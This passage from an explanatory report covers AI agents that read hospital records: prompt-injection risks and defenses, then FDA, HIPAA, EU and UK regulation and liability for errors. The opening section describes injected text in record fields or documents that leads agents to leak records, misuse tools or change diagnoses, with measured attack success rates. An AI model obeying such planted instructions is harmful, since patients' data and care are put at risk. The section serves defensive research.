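A model receives its instructions and the patient's data as text in the same context window, and it can confuse the two. If a letter from another clinic ends with "Please send us her full record," an agent with a messaging tool might act on it, even though it is an ordinary request to hospital staff. An attacker could also put misleading text in a note, a patient's message or an outside document, an attack known as prompt injection.

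Kearns measured the problem in the medical report application, using five small, inexpensive models. The original version gave one agent all the data and tools. The redesigned version divided the work among several agents, gave each one only the data and tools for its part, and had a program look for suspicious text in the request. These are the shares of attacks that succeeded:

| | Original | Redesigned |
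|---|---|---|
| Hostile text in a record field | 42% | 25% |
| Hostile text in retrieved reference material | 31% | 10% |
| Attacks by either route that tried to change the diagnosis | 59% | 40% |
| Attacks by either route with other aims, such as obtaining data or using tools | 22% | 3% |

No attack on the redesigned version disclosed a patient's record. In six cases a model still followed instructions in hostile text and tried to use a tool, but the software blocked the call. This is good evidence for enforcing limits outside the model. But access limits can't stop a model from writing a false diagnosis when writing the diagnosis is its job. When the hostile text was in a record field, attempts to change the diagnosis succeeded almost as often after the redesign (73%) as before (77%).

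The redesign also raised the share of reports without errors from 72.5% to 86.5%, although reports took longer to produce. Kearns wrote the attacks, built the defenses and scored the results alone, and ran each attack once per model and version. The results may differ for larger models.

A more capable model is not necessarily more resistant to prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a public competition with about 271,000 attempts to mislead 13 models. All 13 were vulnerable, and attacks succeeded 0.5% to 8.5% of the time, depending on the model. Resistance depended more on a model's family and training than on its general capability. The tasks were not medical, and the attackers could see the whole conversation, which an outsider usually can't do in a hospital.

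Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *The Model Knows Better*, tested defenses against attempts to change a clinical decision. They added one misleading passage to questions from the US medical licensing exam and gave the questions to MDAgents, a system in which several models can discuss a case. The table shows how often the passage changed a correct answer to the attacker's choice.

| Defense | Qwen3.8-27B | Llama-3.3-70B |
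|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 60.9% |
| A warning in the prompt | 18.7% | 61.1% |
| PromptArmor, which looks for hostile text and removes it | 15.0% | 23.9% |
| Checking clinical judgments against the patient's findings | 3.7% | 7.4% |

Discussion among the models did not reliably help, because they had all read the same misleading passage. The most effective defense, which Sakib and colleagues developed, separates findings, such as symptoms and test results, from judgments, such as diagnoses and recommendations. Another model call checks whether the findings support each judgment, and the software removes unsupported judgments before the system decides again. This defense lowered accuracy on questions without an attack by no more than 0.3 points.

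This works because models can often recognize a bad recommendation when they examine it separately. Jane Doe's creatinine is high, so the check might reject a note that says her kidneys are healthy. It could have more trouble catching an invented creatinine result, since it uses the findings as evidence. The defense was also less effective on a second test with free-text answers, where it reduced the share of harmful answers from 26.5% to 14.1% with Qwen and from 33.3% to 19.9% with Llama.

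None of these tests used a live hospital record, and they don't show how often hostile text appears in one. MIRA's test doesn't show this either, because Ferber and colleagues sent the 880 adversarial prompts to the program that played the patient rather than to the agent with access to the record.

Kearns suggests that important values should bypass the model, although the study did not test this. In the metformin example, the application could copy the creatinine of 1.8 mg/dL and its date directly from obs-5531 and show them beside the model's answer. Hostile text in a note might still change the model's answer, but it couldn't change the copied value, and the clinician could notice any mismatch.

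## Which laws apply, and who answers for a mistake?

Several laws govern language models that read health records. In the United States, medical device law covers some of these tools, and other rules cover access to records, transparency and privacy. The European Union's device rules cover more of the tools. If an error harms a patient, negligence and product liability law determine who pays, but courts have rarely applied either to a language model.

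### When US law treats software as a medical device

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software meant to help diagnose or treat disease. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes decision-support software that meets four criteria. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance dated 29 January, explains how the agency interprets them. The guidance isn't binding, but it indicates when the FDA plans to act. To stay outside device law, the software must:

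1. not analyze medical images, signals from a laboratory instrument or patterns from a monitor;
2. display or analyze medical information, such as diagnoses, individual test results or clinical guidelines;
3. support a health professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgment;
4. let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

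It can be hard to tell a result from a pattern. The FDA does not count software as a device if it uses a hospital patient's daily blood chemistry results to suggest several options for intravenous fluids. But it does count software that uses repeated troponin tests over 24 hours to estimate the size of a heart attack. An assistant with a broad FHIR tool could fetch either kind of data, so its developer has to decide which uses to design and market it for.

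The guidance does not discuss Jane Doe's metformin, but its examples suggest these answers:

| Tool | Example | Likely status |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes results | "Creatinine 1.8 mg/dL on 12 March" | Not a device |
| Recommends a dose | Advice on her metformin | Depends on the options, the urgency and whether her doctor can review the basis |
| Places orders | Changes her dose without approval | Probably a device |

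Software that only displays results doesn't count as decision support, and other parts of the same law can exclude it. A summary involves more selection than a display of results, but the FDA lists patient summaries among the functions that can meet the third criterion.

The dosing tool is harder to classify. At Jane Doe's eGFR of 30.5, her doctor could continue metformin, lower the dose or change the drug. A tool could list these options, even in order of preference, and still meet the third criterion, but it would fail if it gave only one specific instruction. However, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The guidance also lists recommendations that follow a drug's current US label as an example of non-device software. Advice to stop metformin at an eGFR of 22 would fit that example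 well.

Urgency can affect whether software counts as a medical device, even for the same drug. Software that flags low potassium when a doctor prescribes digoxin, a heart drug, can fall outside device law. But software that detects likely digoxin poisoning and recommends the antidote is a device, partly because the doctor has little time to check the recommendation.

An agent that drafts an order fits the FDA's guidance better than one that places the order directly, because in several of the guidance's examples a professional reviews, revises and finalizes the output. An agent that decides on a new dose and activates the order has replaced the doctor's judgment. The guidance has no example of an agent that only enters an order the doctor has already chosen, so that case is less clear.

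### Reviewing an answer when the model chose the data

The fourth criterion is easiest to meet when the software always uses the same types of data. For example, the developer of a kidney calculator can state that it needs creatinine, age and sex. The FDA recommends that developers identify the required inputs, explain how they built and tested the software, and tell the user about missing or unexpected data. It also expects recommendations to be based on inputs "that do not omit material information".

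An agent chooses its inputs separately for each question. In the earlier example, where a creatinine of 2.4 was filed under a local code, Jane Doe's doctor could check every linked result without learning that the most important one was missing. Links to sources therefore meet only part of the FDA's recommendation.

The software can report a missing input only if a developer has listed what that kind of question requires. For other questions, it could show what the model searched, although the FDA has not said whether this would be enough.

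The legal test depends on what the developer intends the software to enable, which favors the agent. One failed search would not automatically make it a device, and the doctor can still open the chart. The FDA also accepts other ways of meeting the criterion. But doctors who can review an answer may not do so, and in the studies described earlier they often accepted faulty drafts. The FDA accounts for this tendency mainly by excluding urgent decisions from the exemption.

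The FDA recommends describing the data behind the software, but developers who build on another company's model may be unable to do so if the supplier hasn't disclosed it. They can still test the finished tool on hospital charts and publish the results.

### What the FDA has left open

On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI, which produces text or images. *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that it does not change policy or settle whether the agency would need new legal powers. Comments closed on 19 October.

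An FDA discussion paper on generative AI medical devices ranks software by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do, according to a consultancy's account, Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). For example, autonomously prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks below autonomously starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. The FDA paper also suggests testing whether agents notice tool errors and stop for human approval before irreversible actions. Both tests would be useful for an agent that writes to a health record.

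But the paper doesn't say which functions are devices, as the law firm Covington points out in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The FDA says only that some agents may be devices and others may not. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers question the agency's authority over software that can do a doctor's job.

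There is little regulatory precedent. MedTech Dive reports that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way, but Innolitics identifies a product from UpDoc that the FDA cleared in December 2025. In that product, a language model handles the conversation and fixed rules determine the decisions, so its clearance would give developers little guidance on a model that makes the clinical decision itself.

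How to regulate tools that hospitals build for themselves, as Stanford and Duke did, is also under debate. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to create separate rules for academic medical centers, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. He opposes both treating their models as commercial devices and leaving them unregulated.

### FHIR interfaces and information blocking

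US law requires record vendors to offer FHIR only if they seek federal certification for their interfaces. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals need certified software for some Medicare programs. A 2020 rule gave these vendors until the end of 2022 to provide standard FHIR access. The required interface lets applications read data about one patient or a group. It does not cover placing orders, so an agent that writes to the record depends on what other interfaces the vendor offers.

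That may change. ONC, the federal office for health IT, says in its HTI-5 final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), that it wants future requirements to "move beyond read-only interactions". It also mentions combining FHIR with MCP. These plans do not currently bind vendors.

The Cures Act separately forbids information blocking, which means unreasonably interfering with the access, exchange or use of electronic health information. Vendors can face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and hospitals can lose some Medicare payments. There are exceptions for reasons such as privacy, security and reasonable fees, so a vendor can refuse an unsafe connection if the refusal meets an exception's conditions.

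Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* explains that the office had proposed stating that "access" and "use" include access and use by autonomous AI systems. In October 2026, the office postponed its decision on this and its other proposed changes to the information blocking rules. The EHR Association (2026), which represents record vendors, welcomed the delay. The existing rules still apply, but they do not settle how much access a vendor must give an agent, which is part of the wider dispute over Epic's terms.

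One court case helps developers whose software operates a record system's screens. PointClickCare, which sells record systems to nursing homes, had used unreadable CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that separate people from bots, to block an analytics company's automated logins. In March 2025, a federal appeals court upheld a temporary order against using them this way, finding that the company would likely succeed in arguing that it was information blocking. The ruling was preliminary, and a vendor with better evidence of a security problem might win.

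### Transparency rules that end on 28 December

Since January 2025, vendors of certified records have had to disclose 31 facts about the predictive tools they supply, including each tool's purpose, training data, test results and known risks. They must also manage the tools' risks. HTI-5 removes both duties. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services* gives the rule's main effective date as 28 December 2026, so the duties remain in the regulations until then.

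The federal office argued that clinicians rarely opened the disclosures and that complying with the rule discouraged investment. Most public comments opposed the removal, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). Some commenters said the disclosures' real readers were the hospital staff who choose and monitor the tools. Nonalgorithmic recommends that hospitals require the same 31 facts in their contracts.

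The old rule applied only when a vendor supplied the tool as part of a certified record, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026). A hospital that connected an outside assistant might not have received the disclosures anyway.

Some of the same information may still be available through device law, because the FDA recommends disclosing a tool's data and test results to meet the fourth criterion. But nobody has to check those disclosures before a hospital starts using an exempt tool. A federal nondiscrimination rule also requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination resulting from decision-support tools.

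### What HIPAA requires of an AI supplier

The US health privacy law, HIPAA, applies to hospitals and to their business associates, the companies that handle identifiable patient data for them. An AI supplier that receives patient charts from a hospital is normally a business associate, and so is a cloud company that stores the data for that supplier. A company that only sells a model for the hospital to run on the hospital's own computers is not a business associate unless it can access patient data, for example through remote support.

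The hospital must sign a contract with the supplier before sharing the data. The contract must limit how the supplier uses the data and require the supplier to protect it, report breaches, and, if feasible, return or destroy the data when the contract ends. The supplier must also follow HIPAA's security rule, which calls for a risk analysis, access controls and audit logs. It must notify the hospital of a breach no later than 60 days after discovering it.

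A supplier can't freely use identifiable charts to train its own products. But the contract may let it de-identify them, and HIPAA no longer covers data that meet its de-identification standard. A hospital that doesn't want its charts used for training should therefore also forbid the supplier from de-identifying them for that purpose.

HIPAA's minimum-necessary rule exempts disclosures to a healthcare provider, and requests by one, for treatment. An AI supplier usually isn't a provider, so the exemption may not allow a hospital to send the supplier whole charts, even if a doctor will use the model's answer.

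HHS, the US health department, finalized changes to the HIPAA privacy rule in November 2026. The main changes described in *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule* (Pennic, 2026) are a 15-day deadline for giving patients their records, free transfers to patients' apps, and sharing with social services.

### The European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, covers software that its maker intends for a medical purpose. It has no general exemption for software whose reasoning a clinician can review. EU guidance excludes software that only stores records, transmits them or performs a simple search, so a tool that quotes Jane Doe's creatinine may fall outside the regulation. A tool that recommends a metformin dose is almost certainly a device.

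The EU's highest court decided a very similar question in 2017, when it held in *Snitem v Philips France* that software is a medical device if it uses a patient's data to detect drug interactions, contraindications and excessive doses. The software does not have to act on the patient's body. The case concerned the previous directive, but the reasoning still applies.

Most software that informs treatment decisions is at least class IIa, so an independent body has to assess it before sale. The class is higher if a wrong decision could cause serious harm. Hospitals can build devices for their own use under lighter rules if they meet conditions such as showing that no equivalent product on the market meets their patients' needs.

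The AI Act adds duties for devices that need this outside assessment, including risk management, logging and human oversight. These are the dates that matter most for record tools:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Suppliers of general-purpose models must document them and inform developers who build on them |
| 2 August 2027 | Original date for the high-risk duties on AI in medical devices |
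| 2 August 2028 | Later date for those duties, under a provisional agreement of May 2026 |
| 26 March 2029 | European Health Data Space: exchange of patient summaries and prescriptions |
| 26 March 2031 | European Health Data Space: exchange of test results, scans and discharge reports |

In December 2025, the Commission also proposed to stop applying the AI Act's high-risk duties directly to medical devices and to relax the rules for classifying software. Developers therefore can't yet be sure which duties a dosing assistant will have to meet in 2028.

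The European Health Data Space, a regulation in force since March 2025, will require record systems to exchange data in a common European format and to log access. It leaves the details to the European Commission and does not name FHIR as the format. The requirements would apply to Jane Doe's prescriptions from 2029 and to her creatinine results from 2031. Makers of medical devices and high-risk AI who claim that their products work with these record systems will also have to meet the interoperability requirements.

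The regulation also lets patients hide parts of their record from clinicians, who will not see that anything is hidden. An empty search could therefore also mean the patient has hidden the result.

### The United Kingdom

Great Britain still regulates medical software under its Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which are based on older EU law. Software that recommends treatment can be a medical device, although many such products fall into a lower risk class than in the EU. NHS England's 2025 guidance on AI scribes says that products that use generative AI to summarize consultations are likely to be medical devices. It does not directly settle whether a tool that searches existing records is one.

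The NHS in England has two further safety standards, DCB0129 for makers of health software and DCB0160 for the organizations that use it. Both require a clinical safety officer and a record of hazards. A hospital could list a missed laboratory code in its record and show how it tests for this error.

### Who pays if the model misses a result?

Suppose Jane Doe's doctor renews her metformin after the model misses the creatinine of 2.4, and she develops lactic acidosis. To win a negligence claim in the United States, she would have to show that someone owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused her illness. She could sue several parties at once.

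| Party | Argument against it | Possible defense |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | Renewed the drug without checking the results screen | A reasonable doctor would have trusted the tool |
| Hospital | Did not test whether the tool could find all creatinine results | It tested the tool properly and trained its staff |
| Record vendor | Its software made the result hard to find | The laboratory sent an incomplete code |
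| AI supplier | Its product reported a failed search as "no kidney tests" | The hospital was responsible for setting up the codes |

The doctor is the most obvious person to sue, because they signed the prescription. Courts generally ask what a reasonably careful doctor would have done. Critics argue that this makes doctors take the blame for flaws they can't see. The counterargument is that the doctor could have opened the results screen, while the supplier never met the patient. If these tools become standard, a doctor might also be sued for not using one.

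Hospitals are usually liable for their employees' negligence and, in many states, for careless choices of equipment and procedures. There is a good argument for holding the hospital largely responsible, because it knows its local codes and can check thousands of charts for errors. Its logs could help either side, since they would show whether anyone had configured the tool to search for CREA.

A claim against a software company is less predictable. Product liability can make a company pay for a defective product without proof of carelessness, but US states differ on whether software is a product. Courts have allowed some claims to go ahead, including one in *Lowe v. Cerner* (2022) that a record system's design had misled doctors about what they had scheduled. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over a teenager's death proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI.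 The parties later settled, so there was no final ruling.

Suppliers may also rely on the learned intermediary rule, under which makers of drugs and devices can usually meet their duty to warn by warning the doctor instead of the patient. A clear warning that the tool may miss locally coded results would strengthen that defense, but it would not excuse every design flaw. Companies can agree by contract which of them reimburses another, but this doesn't normally stop an injured patient from suing.

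In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court blocked many state-law claims over devices that had passed the FDA's most demanding review. Suppliers that stay outside device law don't get this protection, because their tools never went through that review.

Record vendors can also face government action over decision support. In 2020, Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million to resolve US investigations, including one into payments it had taken from an opioid maker to design alerts that encouraged prescribing. That case involved deliberate misconduct, so it offers little guidance on an unintentional retrieval error.

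In the EU, a new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Courts will be able to order companies to disclose evidence, and in some technically complex cases they can presume a product was defective. This could help a patient who can't find out why a model missed a result. The Commission has withdrawn a separate proposal on AI liability, so national law still mostly governs negligence claims against doctors and hospitals. In the UK, it is still uncertain whether software supplied on its own counts as a product under the Consumer Protection Act 1987.

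No court appears to have decided a case yet about a patient harmed by a language model's search of a hospital record. An agent that places orders without approval would raise harder questions, because no doctor would have reviewed the decision, and state laws generally reserve prescribing for licensed professionals. Utah began a trial in January 2026 that lets a company's AI renew some routine prescriptions, but the state had to waive some of its rules first. A hospital would need to establish who the legal prescriber is before letting an agent change Jane Doe's metformin dose by itself.
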